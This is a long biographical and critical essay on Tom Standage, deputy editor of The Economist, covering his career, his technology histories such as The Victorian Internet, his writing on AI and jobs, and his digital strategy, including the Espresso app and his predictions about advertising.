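# Tom Standage: his career, his books and his work at The Economist

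## From Oxford engineering student to deputy editor

Tom Standage (born 1969) is a British journalist and historian of technology. He is deputy editor of The Economist, the London weekly. He also edits The World Ahead, its annual about the coming year, which comes out each November and was formerly called "The World in" followed by the year. He has written seven history books, including *The Victorian Internet* (1998), about the telegraph.

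Standage very probably remains deputy editor in late 2026, though the evidence for this is weaker than for his editorship of the annual. The editor's letter for The World Ahead 2027 carries his name. It appeared in Russian translation on 17 November as The Economist's *Мир вступает в опасную эпоху. Вот что ждет человечество в 2027 году* (2026) ("The world is entering a dangerous era. Here is what awaits humanity in 2027"). WFA's *The World Ahead 2027 with Tom Standage (The Economist)*, an undated event page from the World Federation of Advertisers, calls him deputy editor, but its blurb promises the themes of "The World Ahead 2026", so somebody may have reused the previous year's text. A firmly dated description comes from January 2026, when an American radio programme introduced him as deputy editor in The World's *Brace for a head spinning 2026* (2026).

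### A newspaper without bylines

The Economist calls itself a newspaper, though it looks like a magazine. James Wilson, a Scottish hat manufacturer, founded it in 1843 to campaign for free trade, and its editors have never pretended to be neutral on the subject. Standage regards that as a virtue. In May 2014 he told an Oxford seminar, according to the Reuters Institute's *News in the digital age, and how The Economist fits in*, that transparency matters more than objectivity: a publication may be as biased as it likes, provided that it tells people its biases. (The institute is the university's centre for the study of journalism.)

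Almost no articles in The Economist carry a byline. When Standage answered readers' questions on Reddit around the start of 2013, several asked why. He put it down partly to inertia. Bylines used to be rare in all publications, and The Economist kept to that custom while its rivals adopted what he called "rampant byline inflation". He added that the editors want every article to have the same collective voice, and that many articles are the work of several people.

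He also described how an article gets into print. A journalist writes it, a section editor edits it, the head of the department edits it again and a proofreader checks it. Leaders, the unsigned opinion articles that state The Economist's position, go to the department head and then to the editor-in-chief. The journalists debate those positions in the editorial meeting, and the editor-in-chief decides if no clear consensus emerges. The staff of about 80 journalists was small enough for this to work. Some 40 of them squeezed into the editor's office every Monday morning, where Standage usually sat on a window sill.

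All this makes it risky to infer Standage's opinions from The Economist. A leader on AI or telecoms gives the paper's position, and a reader has no way to tell whether he drafted it, argued against it in the meeting or had no part in it. The anonymity is incomplete, since people in the industry knew which pieces were his when he covered telecoms, and the paper's media directory shows who covers what. But articles go through two rounds of editing, so knowing who drafted one doesn't establish whose opinion it expresses.

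His books are safer to attribute to him, as are his pieces in the few parts of The Economist that carry names. Special reports, which are long sets of linked articles on one subject, name their author. So does the editor's letter in the annual, and *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2024* carries his byline.

Interviews are also evidence of Standage's opinions, although he sometimes speaks for The Economist in them. When a Reddit user asked what Britain should do about its struggling economy, he replied that this was not his specialist subject, then gave the paper's position as "our view", which was that George Osborne, then chancellor, was mostly doing the right things. Asked about the economist Paul Krugman, he distinguished his own view from the paper's, saying that he did not agree with Krugman on everything "and nor does The Economist". His opinions and the paper's presumably overlap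 a good deal, since he also remarked that people who dislike its politics tend not to want to work there.

### From AI to the internet

Standage went to Worcester College, Oxford, in 1987. Lofthouse (2021), an interview for the university's alumni site about Standage's book *A Brief History of Motion*, gives his degree as Engineering and Computing Science. Other biographies call the second half "computer science" or "theoretical computing", but they differ more in wording than in fact.

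Standage wanted to use his degree to build AI. He told the interviewer Chris Sutcliffe in late 2020, "AI didn’t work in the 90s, so I went into journalism instead." The commercial AI of the 1980s relied on expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written by hand after questioning specialists. Companies found them expensive to maintain and useless outside their narrow subjects. Neural networks, which learn from examples, needed more data and computing power than was available. Investors and governments withdrew their money in a slump that researchers call an AI winter.

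Standage got into journalism simply because he knew how to use the internet, which he calls "my ticket into journalism" in *Eight lessons for journalists and publishers on predicting the future*, an article in the trade paper Press Gazette (Burrell, 2020). Few people outside universities had used the internet at the start of the 1990s, and newspapers would soon need people who had.

Both accounts date from the same few weeks of 2020, some thirty years after the event. In the conversation with Sutcliffe, Standage also used the line about AI to introduce a funny story about how he had "interviewed" GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2019. His account sounds like an anecdote he has told before, but the dates support it. A student who started in 1987 would have finished around 1990 or 1991, when the AI slump was well under way and the World Wide Web was just opening to the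 public.

He began as a freelance technology writer and then joined The Guardian while it was setting up its first website. He wanted the site to look and feel like the newspaper. "I wrote a script to render the headlines in the right font," he recalled at the seminar that the Reuters Institute summarised. Browsers at the time could generally show only the fonts on the reader's own computer, so newspapers that wanted to keep their typeface usually had to turn the words into pictures.

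From there he moved to the Daily Telegraph, where he became deputy editor of Connected, its technology section. His job title comes from *Tom Standage*, an author biography from about 2001 on The Globalist, a website about world affairs. According to the same biography, he also wrote about science and technology for The Independent, the Financial Times, Wired and FEED, an early web magazine. His biographers give no dates for the Guardian and Telegraph jobs, except that both came before 1998.

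### Up the editorial chain

Standage joined The Economist as science correspondent in 1998, the year his first book was published. In 2013 he told Reddit users that the paper's editors "basically ignore the CVs" and read each applicant's sample article, looking for a brilliant idea or a perfect imitation of the house style, and ideally both. If the paper hired the same way in 1998, his engineering degree would have made little difference. He was especially fond of the science and technology pages, which he used to turn to first when he was a reader.

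His subject as a correspondent soon widened beyond science, and by about 2001 The Globalist was calling him "science and technology correspondent". He covered telecoms, and Burrell writes that in 2001 he travelled to Japan to see how 3G phones were affecting their users. He was less impressed by the faster connection than by the colour screens, the cameras and the apps that teenagers could download.

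He then became technology editor, a post that Chris Anderson, later the editor of Wired, had held before him. Nobody seems to have recorded the date, and publishers' biographies from the mid-2000s disagree on the title. Barnes & Noble's *Tom Standage* has "technology editor" and Penguin Random House's *Tom Standage* has "technology correspondent", though both mention the book he published in 2005. Standage himself uses "technology editor", as do most later biographies. One of the two texts may have been out of date.

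The date for Technology Quarterly is firmer. Standage edited this supplement on emerging technology from 2003, according to Edge's *Tom Standage*, an undated biography on a website where scientists and writers publish essays. The biography is careless, crediting him with "three books" and then listing five, two of them with garbled titles, but it is unusually specific about his jobs. The supplement had no staff. Freelancers wrote most of it, and Standage edited it alone. His only test for a subject was whether he found it interesting. After years of covering technology he had seen many stories recur, so he looked for things he had not heard of. Technology Quarterly in those years is therefore better evidence of his interests than anything else unsigned in The Economist, though his choice of a subject reveals little about his opinion of it. He kept the supplement through several changes of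 job and was still editing it in 2013.

As business editor, he moved from covering technology to covering companies in general, and from writing towards running a section. The section editor is the first person to edit a correspondent's copy. The paper went to press every Thursday morning, so section editors stayed in the office until about ten on Wednesday night and were back at half past seven. Standage thought the weekly deadline was a good discipline, and said it must be odd to work in an industry without that kind of clarity.

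Standage next became business affairs editor. According to Edge, he ran the back half of the magazine, which covered business, finance, economics, and science and technology. He therefore seems to have been one of the department heads who edit each article a second time, with several section editors under him, including whoever had taken over his old pages. Some later biographies, including the one WFA uses, omit the post and go straight from business editor to digital editor. But The Drum's *The Economist elevates deputy editor Tom Standage to group management team* (2015), a news item in a marketing trade paper, lists it between those two, and there is no reason to doubt it. He must have held both business posts between the mid-2000s and about 2012.

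By the start of 2013 he was digital editor. According to his Edge biography, he oversaw the website and the editions for mobile phones, tablets and e-readers. Publishers had little reason to make tablet editions before the iPad went on sale in 2010, so the biography almost certainly dates from 2010 or later. The Drum also calls him editor-in-chief of Economist.com.

The work combined editing and software management. Standage told Reddit users that his team had fixed bugs instead of adding features in the previous year because the apps had given so much trouble. He said the Android version had run very slowly on one new tablet until they reworked it. The blog writers disagreed with each other in public, which a single collective voice does not allow for, so the paper let them sign posts with their initials, although four members of staff shared the initials "J.P."

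He still did some work on the print edition. On some Wednesdays he took a turn as night editor, giving the pages an extra check before they went to the printer, and he admitted to missing "the catharsis of print publication".

The organisers of the Oxford seminar billed Standage as digital editor on 7 May 2014. He had become deputy editor by 6 March 2015, when The Drum reported that he was joining the management team of The Economist Group, which owns the paper. His brief was to extend the digital strategy and develop new products. Chris Stibbs, the group's chief executive, described him as "leading this area on behalf of the Group", so he now had authority in the business as well as the newsroom.

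That same Friday he was scheduled to appear at a conference in London, in a session on whether people or software should tailor the news readers get on their phones. The organisers' biography of him, the Online News Association's *Tom Standage*, describes the deputy editor's job as overseeing strategy and output on digital platforms, including the web, apps and social media. By that description, he kept most of his work as digital editor when he was promoted.

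Standage remained in charge of digital strategy for years. CCFGB's *Tom Standage*, an undated speaker's biography from the French chamber of commerce in Britain, lists him as responsible for digital strategy and for new products, including the daily briefing app Espresso and Economist Films, the paper's video arm. In December 2020 Burrell still called him head of digital strategy as well as deputy editor, and introduced him as the new editor of the annual. WFA's biography of him for its World Ahead 2027 event lists only the deputy editorship and the annual as his current posts. That biography is short and may leave things out, so it is weak evidence that he has handed digital strategy to someone else.

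## History books and the use of the past to judge new technology

Most of Standage's writing about technology compares something new with something old. He told Burrell in 2020 that he tries "to draw analogies between the historical past and something happening today", because patterns in history help predict how society will respond to similar developments.

He describes this as a habit more than a procedure, but his books follow similar steps. He starts with a new technology and asks what people do with it. Then he looks for an older technology that did a similar job for an earlier society, even if it worked on quite different principles. He collects what people said and did when the older one arrived, including their hopes, panics, crimes and attempts at regulation. He treats whatever turns up in both periods as human behavior that is likely to recur. He then has to ask where the likeness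 fails, which matters for prediction because people may react in the same way to two machines that have different effects.

### The telegraph and the internet

The older technology in *The Victorian Internet* is the electric telegraph, which replaced signal towers. In 1791 the French brothers Claude and René Chappe sent a message ten miles in four minutes with a mechanical signalling device, and France and England later built lines of towers. The towers were expensive and useless in the dark, and anyone in sight of them could read the messages. The electric telegraph had none of these faults. Samuel Morse opened his line from Washington to Baltimore in May 1844, and by the early 1870s cables linked the continents.

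Anthony Smith, then president of Magdalen College, Oxford, described many of Standage's parallels in Times Higher Education's *19th-century cyberspace* (1998), most of them familiar to anyone who had read a newspaper in the 1990s. Otherwise sensible people believed that the telegraph would bring universal peace, because nations that could communicate instantly would not misunderstand each other. Confidence tricksters used the telegraph, and so did the police to catch criminals. Telegraph operators proposed marriage in Morse code, and some couples held their weddings by telegraph. Governments had been reluctant to try the inventors' schemes, but people were soon arguing about how far the state should control the network.

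Standage also claimed that the telegraph changed society more than the internet did. John Alden, an anthropologist and archaeologist, explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *Review of ‘The Victorian Internet’* that the telegraph introduced instant long-distance communication, while the internet made more of it available. In 1840s America, messages travelled by boat, train or horse. People who first went online in the 1990s already had telephones, radio and television, and could ring a broker for a stock price.

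The comparison is persuasive for the internet of 1998, but it depends on treating the telegraph and the internet as ways of sending messages quickly. A telegram needed a trained operator and usually went to one recipient. The internet lets almost anyone publish to everyone else at very little cost, and that difference became more important after the book came out.

Alden thought the book delightful. He praised Standage for moving quickly between highlights and letting readers spot the parallels, but warned that it would not suit anyone who wanted detailed biography, finance or engineering. Smith also found it extremely readable, but he thought Standage was preoccupied mainly with the parallels, which he considered valid but superficial. He wanted to know how the telegraph helped create an age of experts, how the price of a telegram reinforced the class order, and how people's ideas of time,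 space and cultural difference changed.

Smith identified a real limit of the method. A historian who searches the past for things that resemble the present will easily recognise romances and swindles, but slower changes are harder to find because nobody yet knows what their modern counterparts are. Smith also remarked drily that the lesson of the book was to accept whatever technology offers, to avoid "the mockery of posterity". The telegraph's doubters look foolish because it succeeded, whereas a history of failed inventions would make doubters look wiser.

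### Chess, pamphlets and cars

*The Turk* (2002) is about a supposed chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, first showed in Vienna in 1770. It was a life-sized figure in Turkish dress, seated at a cabinet full of clockwork, and it beat most of its opponents. A human player hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. Audiences argued for decades over whether a machine could play chess, and Standage regards this as an 18th-century debate about AI. The comparison holds even though the Turk was a fraud, because spectators had to judge from its behaviour alone whether a machine was reasoning.

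The Turk also helped inspire Edmund Cartwright, an English clergyman, to invent a power loom. He recalled arguing in 1784 that a weaving machine could hardly be more difficult to build than one that played chess.

For *Writing on the Wall* (2013), his history of social media, Standage turned from the telegraph to the ways people shared news before the mass-circulation newspaper. One example is the campaign Martin Luther began in 1517 against the Catholic church's sale of indulgences. Luther's pamphlets spread without a central publisher. Printers in one German town after another reprinted them because they sold, and readers passed them on to friends. Standage compares the reprints to the "likes" and shares that spread a post today. He concludes that the mass media of the past two centuries were the exception and that social media revived an older pattern. The comparison is weaker on who chooses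 what people read, since no company in Luther's Germany ranked pamphlets for each reader.

Standage has used this history in arguments about his own industry. In his 2020 conversation with Sutcliffe, he said that news organisations had built their lucrative advertising monopolies only from the mid-19th century, when distributing news over long distances was expensive. He therefore rejected publishers' complaints that technology companies had taken money that was rightfully theirs, calling this "a misreading of history".

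*A Brief History of Motion* (2021) contains Standage's best example of a historical analogy that fails. America's bestselling car in 1897 was electric, the Columbia, made by the Pope Manufacturing Company. Electric cars then lost to petrol because their batteries were heavy, slow to charge and gave them little range. That defeat doesn't mean they must lose again, because batteries have changed. Standage told Lofthouse that in 2003 Alan Cocconi and Tom Gage powered a car called the tzero with thousands of lithium-ion camcorder batteries, and that their work led to Tesla. He also invoked Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 and under which each doubling of the total number of a product ever made cuts its cost by a roughly constant percentage. More battery factories should therefore make electric cars cheaper and weaken the old objection to them.

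The book opens with the heaps of horse dung on late 19th-century streets. The car got rid of the dung but brought exhaust fumes, traffic jams and road deaths. Standage nearly called the book "The Paradox of the Car", but insisted it was not anti-car.

His other three histories depend less on analogy. *The Neptune File* (2000) is about the discovery of Neptune in 1846, after mathematicians had worked out its position from its pull on Uranus. *A History of the World in 6 Glasses* (2005) tells world history through beer, wine, spirits, coffee, tea and cola. In *An Edible History of Humanity* (2009), Standage traces the history of food from the first farmers to the Green Revolution, the 20th-century jump in crop yields, and shows how rulers and armies used food as a source of power.

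Those are the seven books he wrote. Lists of his works often include books he edited, such as *The Future of Technology* (2005), a collection of articles from The Economist. He also edited *Uncommon Knowledge* (2019), another collection of the paper's journalism, which Google lists among his books. He seems to have written no new history book since 2021.

### The machinery question returns

Standage applied the method to AI in June 2016, in a six-part special report for The Economist called "The return of the machinery question". Aguilar's *Artificial intelligence. The return of the machinery question* (2016), a Spanish summary of the first article, quotes the introduction, in which Standage said history could provide "some helpful clues".

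The title refers to an argument that David Ricardo, the leading economist of his day, started in 1821. He had thought that machinery benefited everyone, but in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* he admitted that workers had a point in believing that machines often harmed them.

Standage had good reason to revive the question in 2016. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, had begun to work well in search engines, translation and fraud detection. Investors had put a record $8.5bn into AI companies in 2015, nearly four times as much as in 2010. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

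Standage's argument about jobs drew heavily on the economist James Bessen. A long extract reproduced on the blog of Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, uses the example of American weaving. During the 19th century, machines took over part of the job, weavers concentrated on the rest, and the amount of coarse cloth one weaver could make in an hour rose 50-fold. Cloth became cheaper, people bought far more of it, and the number of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900.

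That argument depends on demand. If each weaver produced 50 times as much and there were four times as many weavers, output must have risen about 200-fold, assuming they worked similar hours. If Americans had wanted only 20 times as much cloth, more than half of the weavers' jobs would have disappeared. Bessen found a similar pattern in modern offices: between 1982 and 2012, employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, such as graphic design. Standage thought the same seemed true so far of fields adopting AI. He expected workers to need new skills, but did not expect machines to put most of them out of work.

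The same issue carried an unsigned leader, reposted as The Economist's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2016), which drew the same comparison with the early 19th century. Wladawsky-Berger quotes from the signed report and apparently from this leader too, without distinguishing them. The leader seems to be the source of a warning that the 19th-century transition was "traumatic" and that decades passed before wages fully reflected growth, so it is safer to attribute that warning to the paper than to Standage.

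*Re-educating Rita*, the special report's article on education and welfare, shows his own policy views more clearly. When factories needed workers who could read and count, employers were reluctant to teach them in case they left for a rival, so governments introduced universal schooling. Standage thought AI might force a similar change, towards training throughout working life. He favoured short courses alongside a job, more vocational education and better certification, so that employers could tell which courses were good. Online teaching was promising, but most students did not finish. Of the 160,000 people who signed up for Sebastian Thrun's Stanford course on AI in 2011, 23,000 completed it.

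Standage was sceptical about universal basic income, a fixed payment to everyone in place of other benefits. If America divided its existing welfare spending, excluding health care, equally among its citizens, each would get only about $6,000 a year. The poorest would be worse off, and the rich would receive money they did not need. He suggested that a negative income tax or tax credits for low earners might be more practical. He also worried that automation might have closed off the move from farm work to factory work in poor countries. Manufacturing's share of employment peaked at 45% in Britain, just before the first world war, but at no more than 15% in Brazil, India and China.

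The article on uncontrollable AI was called "Frankenstein's paperclips". The title refers to Mary Shelley's novel and to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. According to the article's subtitle, "techies" did not believe AI would run out of control. According to Aguilar's *Frankenstein’s paperclips* (2016), another Spanish summary, the article cited researchers who thought the fear owed more to science fiction than to science. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there.

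Standage gave more weight to near-term dangers. An app called FindFace could identify a stranger from a photograph, and an authoritarian government might use it to work out who had attended a protest years earlier. Researchers disagreed about weapons. Yoshua Bengio wanted a complete ban on military uses of AI, while Ronald Arkin thought machines might behave more ethically than frightened soldiers.

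Historical analogy is of little help in judging the fear of uncontrollable AI. People have long told stories about created beings that turn on their makers, but no earlier machine could improve itself, so there is no precedent to test the fear against. Ng's comparison also assumed that dangerous machines were a long way off, and it becomes less reassuring as AI improves. The article described one proposal to spread the technology widely so that no single system became too powerful. Its example was OpenAI, founded the previous December to publish all its research, but it also reported the objection that wide distribution would make AI harder to control. OpenAI has since stopped publishing all its research.

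### Have the fears always been wrong?

By late 2020 Standage was putting his case on jobs more strongly. He told Burrell that the idea that machines will take all our jobs has "always been wrong", citing the growth in the number of weavers over the 19th century. He added that forecasts of job losses had kept shrinking and that the consensus was now that automation would create jobs. He does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the claim since.

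He did not say which country's weavers he meant. If he meant the American weavers in his 2016 report, their fourfold increase is less impressive than it sounds, because the population of the United States grew almost sixfold between 1830 and 1900, from about 13m to 76m. Weavers therefore became a smaller share of the population.

Britain, where the machinery question began, is a harder case for him. Spinning was mechanised first, which made yarn cheaper and gave home weavers more work. Then factories installed power looms. Handloom workers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 but less than 100 by 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. The power looms created relatively few factory jobs, so displaced weavers had no obvious alternative work. The wage figures come from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), which found that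 cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. They think the textile workers' experience probably changed Ricardo's mind. The MIT Stone Center's summary of their work, *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), states this more firmly.

A count of weavers in 1900 doesn't show what happened to these people, most of whom had died by then. They correctly feared that machines would ruin their own livelihoods.

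Standage's words can be read more narrowly, since he was talking about machines taking *all* our jobs. That has never happened, and the best defence of the narrower claim is in *The jobs apocalypse*, an unsigned Economist article from May 2026. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m in 1760 to 12m in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest. Wages grew slowly, but no more slowly than in the previous half-century, and the article attributes much of the hardship to war and tariffs on imported grain. It concludes that no technology has ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. This is compatible with what happened to the handloom weavers, who were one trade in a growing workforce.

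The evidence on AI is mixed so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records up to September 2025 from ADP, America's largest payroll software provider. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping someone do it. The researchers updated the study in August 2026, and a Slashdot headline, *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests that the pattern has persisted.

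Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in a government household survey. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result. Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, also saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

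These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu measured whether graduates were unemployed. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as a loss in the first study but not in the second. Young people may therefore be losing good openings without unemployment rising, which would be a milder version of what happened to the weavers.

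None of this supports the forecast of mass unemployment, but it doesn't support Standage's "always" either. The consensus he described in 2020 has also gone. Amodei has warned of unemployment of 10–20%, while official American forecasters expect total employment to grow by 3% between 2024 and 2034. Earlier machines left people plenty of tasks that only they could do, and AI may leave fewer. In its May article, The Economist accepted that better AI could make the current data obsolete. It suggested watching America for output per person growing by more than 2.5% a year while real wages stay weak and profits jump, and for heavy job losses across many industries, probably in a recession.

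## A digital strategy built on products that readers can finish and pay for

While Standage was writing about how other trades coped with new machines, he was also responsible for The Economist's digital strategy. The fullest account of that strategy is *The Economist’s Tom Standage on digital strategy* (Lichterman, 2015), an interview for Nieman Lab, a Harvard website about the news business. Many publishers at the time gave their articles away online and hoped advertising would support them. Standage thought they would fail, and wanted readers to pay.

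Standage thought people paid The Economist to save them time. Subscribers spent about an hour and a half a week with it, and its journalists chose and condensed the news for them. The selection had to be short enough that readers could finish it and feel free to do something else, a quality Standage calls "finishability". He said that nobody can finish the internet or Twitter, and that nobody really finishes the New York Times. The app offered readers the same service as the print edition, so he saw no need to push them from print to digital. He describes The World Ahead as a yearly product of the same kind.

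He later gave Sutcliffe an example of what readers wanted. After the attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in 2015, The Economist published a news report the same day and an analysis around the next morning. The analysis did much better, because readers could get the news from many other places. This is only one case, and it supports his belief in analysis more than his belief that readers want something they can finish.

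Standage wanted the same journalists to write for print and screen. A separate web team might have known less about its subjects and praised an idea online that the weekly attacked in print. The Economist had once used a small internal team for some online work but merged it back into the main staff. Zanny Minton Beddoes, who became editor-in-chief in early 2015, went further. At the Monday meeting she asked for explainers, audio and interactive graphics alongside printed articles, and journalists had to perform well in digital formats too.

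Bringing in the business staff was harder. The journalists worked in St James's and the managers across London in Canary Wharf, and Standage was proud of the separation. But new digital products needed journalists, programmers and marketers to work together. At another Oxford seminar, in May 2015, he talked of poking holes in the wall between the editorial and business sides without destroying it, according to the Reuters Institute's summary.

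### Prices and advertising

In April 2015 an American could subscribe to either the print or the digital edition for $130 a year, or to both for $165. An accountant could value print in the bundle at its standalone price of $130 and attribute the remaining $35, or 21% of the payment, to digital. He could equally value digital at $130, or 79%, and attribute the rest to print. The prices give no reason to prefer either method, and an even split of $82.50 each would be just as arbitrary.

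If The Economist had sold 100,000 of these bundles, it could have reported digital revenue of either $3.5m or $13m without any reader behaving differently. Standage had a similar complaint about subscriber counts. The digital-only number looked small because it left out everyone who paid for both print and digital. This made The Economist seem further behind than it was, though he said he was happy for rivals to believe that.

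He cared more about how revenue divided between readers and advertisers. Readers already supplied most of it, and he told Lichterman that The Economist was "pretty much expecting" advertising to go away. Young people were installing ad blockers, and advertisers had started to check whether anyone saw their ads. Often nobody did, because the ads sat too far down the page. Automated ad trading was also lowering ad prices. Standage planned to replace some of the advertising revenue by selling sponsorship of conferences and research papers. He refused to publish ads with the same software as articles, which was one definition of "native" advertising, or advertising that resembles journalism.

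He went further in a chapter for *Last Words?*, a January 2017 book about the decline of print. He called it a "fantasy" that print publishers could replace their lost income with online ads, since Google and Facebook took most of the online advertising money in the West. By then The Economist got 65% of its revenue from circulation, and it used social networks to find subscribers. It gave Facebook a handful of complete articles each week and posted links to the rest, and visitors to its website could read a few articles before they had to pay. Standage reckoned that 60% of Americans had never heard of The Economist.

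The Economist's chief marketing officer, Michael Brunt, also bought targeted ads on Facebook and Google, and the cost of winning a new subscriber fell by 20% in a year. The figure comes from *The Economist Espresso* (Van den Bossche, 2015), an interview with Brunt and Standage in an academic journal. Brunt also defended the high subscription price, saying that competitors had cut their prices to keep readers and then could not raise them again.

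### Espresso

The weekly gave readers nothing new to finish between issues, so Standage proposed a daily briefing app, Espresso. He built the first prototypes himself and worked out the content with Emma Duncan, then deputy editor. Colleagues commented on trial issues. He told Sutcliffe that he took the idea to the board, got funding and launched the app in six months as "an internal startup". The team spent a month producing complete daily issues for practice before the app came out in November 2014.

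Standage did not ask customers beforehand whether they wanted the product. By 2020 he was critical of publishers who worked that way. He said they tended to hire people, launch a product and hope it succeeded, whereas a technology company would test a rough version on users first. By then The Economist had built up a larger product team, which he thought developed ideas more rigorously than he and his colleagues had.

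Espresso was made up of items of about 150 words, roughly what fits on a phone screen. The staff called them "chunks", and most looked ahead to the day's events. Readers who skipped to the end saw how many items they had left, and those who had read them all got a quotation. The items did not link to other websites, though some linked to older Economist articles. Espresso carried some advertising, despite Standage's doubts about it. In 2015 Microsoft's ads appeared between the items, with a note that the company had no say in the journalism.

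Existing subscribers got Espresso free. Standage told Lichterman that everyone else paid $3 a month, and Van den Bossche gives the same price. The Reuters Institute's summary gives $50 a year, $14 more than twelve monthly payments. The lower price is more reliable because it comes from a transcript of Standage's own words. The summary also puts the launch a year before the seminar, when it was only six months before.

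By April 2015, people had downloaded Espresso about 600,000 times. It reached about 120,000 readers a day and 200,000 a week, and 175,000 subscribers to the weekly had activated their free access. At the seminar seven weeks later, Standage put downloads at 800,000 but gave the same daily and weekly reach. Either he was repeating the April reach figures or the extra downloads had brought in few regular readers.

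People who used Espresso used it often, with about three-fifths of a week's readers opening it on any given day. But most people who had downloaded it did not open it in a given week, and many of its regular readers were probably already subscribers. Espresso was also meant to lead new readers to the weekly, but in mid-2015 it was too early to tell whether people who paid only for the app would ever buy the more expensive weekly.

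### Feeling informed and being informed

Standage's wording gave his critics something to object to. He told Lichterman that The Economist sold "the feeling of being informed", and that links would undermine a "reassuring impression" that one article was enough.

Mathew Ingram, a journalist who writes about the media, replied that The Economist was selling an illusion. He accepted that it was an appealing one, and that reaching the end of a newspaper can be satisfying. But he thought an article without links might as well have stayed in print, because links let readers check an article, test its assumptions and find out more.

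The economist Brad DeLong joined the debate the day after the interview appeared, in Equitable Growth's *Matthew Ingram vs. Tom Standage*. He argued that a newspaper that concentrates on becoming a trusted intermediary may succeed, while one that concentrates on seeming trustworthy will certainly fail. He also complained about people who read 1,000 words in The Economist and sincerely believe they know it all. *The Internet Never Ends* (2015), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, sided with Ingram and accused Standage of denial.

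Standage left out links because his journalists had already followed them and put anything interesting into the article, so readers did not have to worry about missing something. He thought a 600-word story about a scientific paper should save people from having to read the paper. He also said that The Economist did link to background material, including scientific papers, so Ingram exaggerated when he wrote that it did not link to outside websites. Ingram's criticism fits Espresso better than the weekly.

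This answer suits a reader who is short of time, but not one who doubts the article. The doubtful reader is worse off with The Economist than with most newspapers, because its articles have no bylines and he can't judge the author's expertise either. Listing one or two sources at the end of each Espresso item would have met much of Ingram's objection without interrupting anyone, and the app already had room there for links to The Economist's own articles.

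DeLong's point is harder to test. Renewals are evidence that subscribers feel well informed, but subscribers would also feel well informed if they didn't know that the editors had left out something important.

### How his predictions turned out

In his 2017 chapter, Standage expected display advertising, the ads that appear around articles, to have "pretty much vanished by 2025". He did not make clear whether he meant The Economist's advertising or everybody's.

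The prediction is hard to check for The Economist. *Subscriptions growth fuels record revenue year for The Economist* (Tobitt, 2025), an account of the group's annual report, says that subscriptions brought in £244.7m of its £368.5m revenue in the year to March 2025, but gives no separate figure for display advertising. The group was still selling advertising of some kind in 2026. *The Economist credits video for subscription, revenue surge* (Fischer, 2026) counts it with sponsorship, events and research subscriptions in an enterprise division that took £62.9m in the six months to September. Display ads may have shrunk to a very small part of that total, but the total alone doesn't show whether they have.

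Standage also wrote that the readers' share of revenue was rising, but it has since stayed roughly level. He put it at 65%, Press Gazette reported 68% for the year to March 2021, and Tobitt's figures for 2025 work out at 66%. The categories may differ slightly, because he counted all circulation and the later figures cover only subscriptions. Other income, some of it from the sponsorship he favoured in 2015, has grown alongside subscriptions. Anthropic, for example, was sponsoring Insider, a video series for subscribers, when Tobitt (2026) wrote *Premium video has boosted subscriber retention for The Economist*.

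If he meant the whole industry, he was probably wrong. Advertising still supplied about a quarter of the Guardian's American revenue in the year to March 2026, according to Axios's *The Guardian posts record U.S. revenue of $81M* (2026). That would be roughly $20m, though some of it may not be display advertising.

Standage's clearest mistake was about The Guardian. In 2015 he doubted that online advertising could support its newsroom of 964 people, and in 2017 he wrote that asking people to pay voluntarily for something free "doesn't really work". By late 2020 he had changed his mind, telling Sutcliffe, "I was wrong, and I'm happy to say I was wrong!"

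The evidence against his original view has since grown stronger. Readers' donations made up 70.7% of the Guardian's American revenue in the year to March 2026. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue* that the paper's digital revenue from readers worldwide rose by 17% in a year. Most of the American donors give regularly, so their donations are much like subscription income. Standage was right that readers would have to replace advertisers, but he underestimated how many would pay without a paywall.

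He misjudged some start-ups too. In 2015 he expected a shakeout among news companies that relied on investors' money, but he made an exception for BuzzFeed and Vice, which also worked as advertising agencies and which he thought might be "the new model". BuzzFeed closed its news division in 2023, and Vice filed for bankruptcy the same year. He was more perceptive about Instant Articles, the Facebook feature that hosted publishers' work. He warned that Facebook could change the terms at any time, and Facebook's owner dropped the feature in 2023.

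The Economist had nearly 1.36m subscriptions in September 2026, up from 1.29m in March, as Katz reported in *The Economist Group's Operating Profit Jumps 24% as Subscriptions Grow* (2026). Digital-only subscriptions rose from 44% of the total in 2021 to 68% in 2025, so readers moved to digital without Standage forcing them to. Subscribers are also getting older, although one purpose of Espresso was to attract younger readers. Their median age rose from 51 in 2015 to 61, as Tani reported in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (2026). A spokesperson told Tani that newer products, such as podcast subscriptions, had brought in a younger group.

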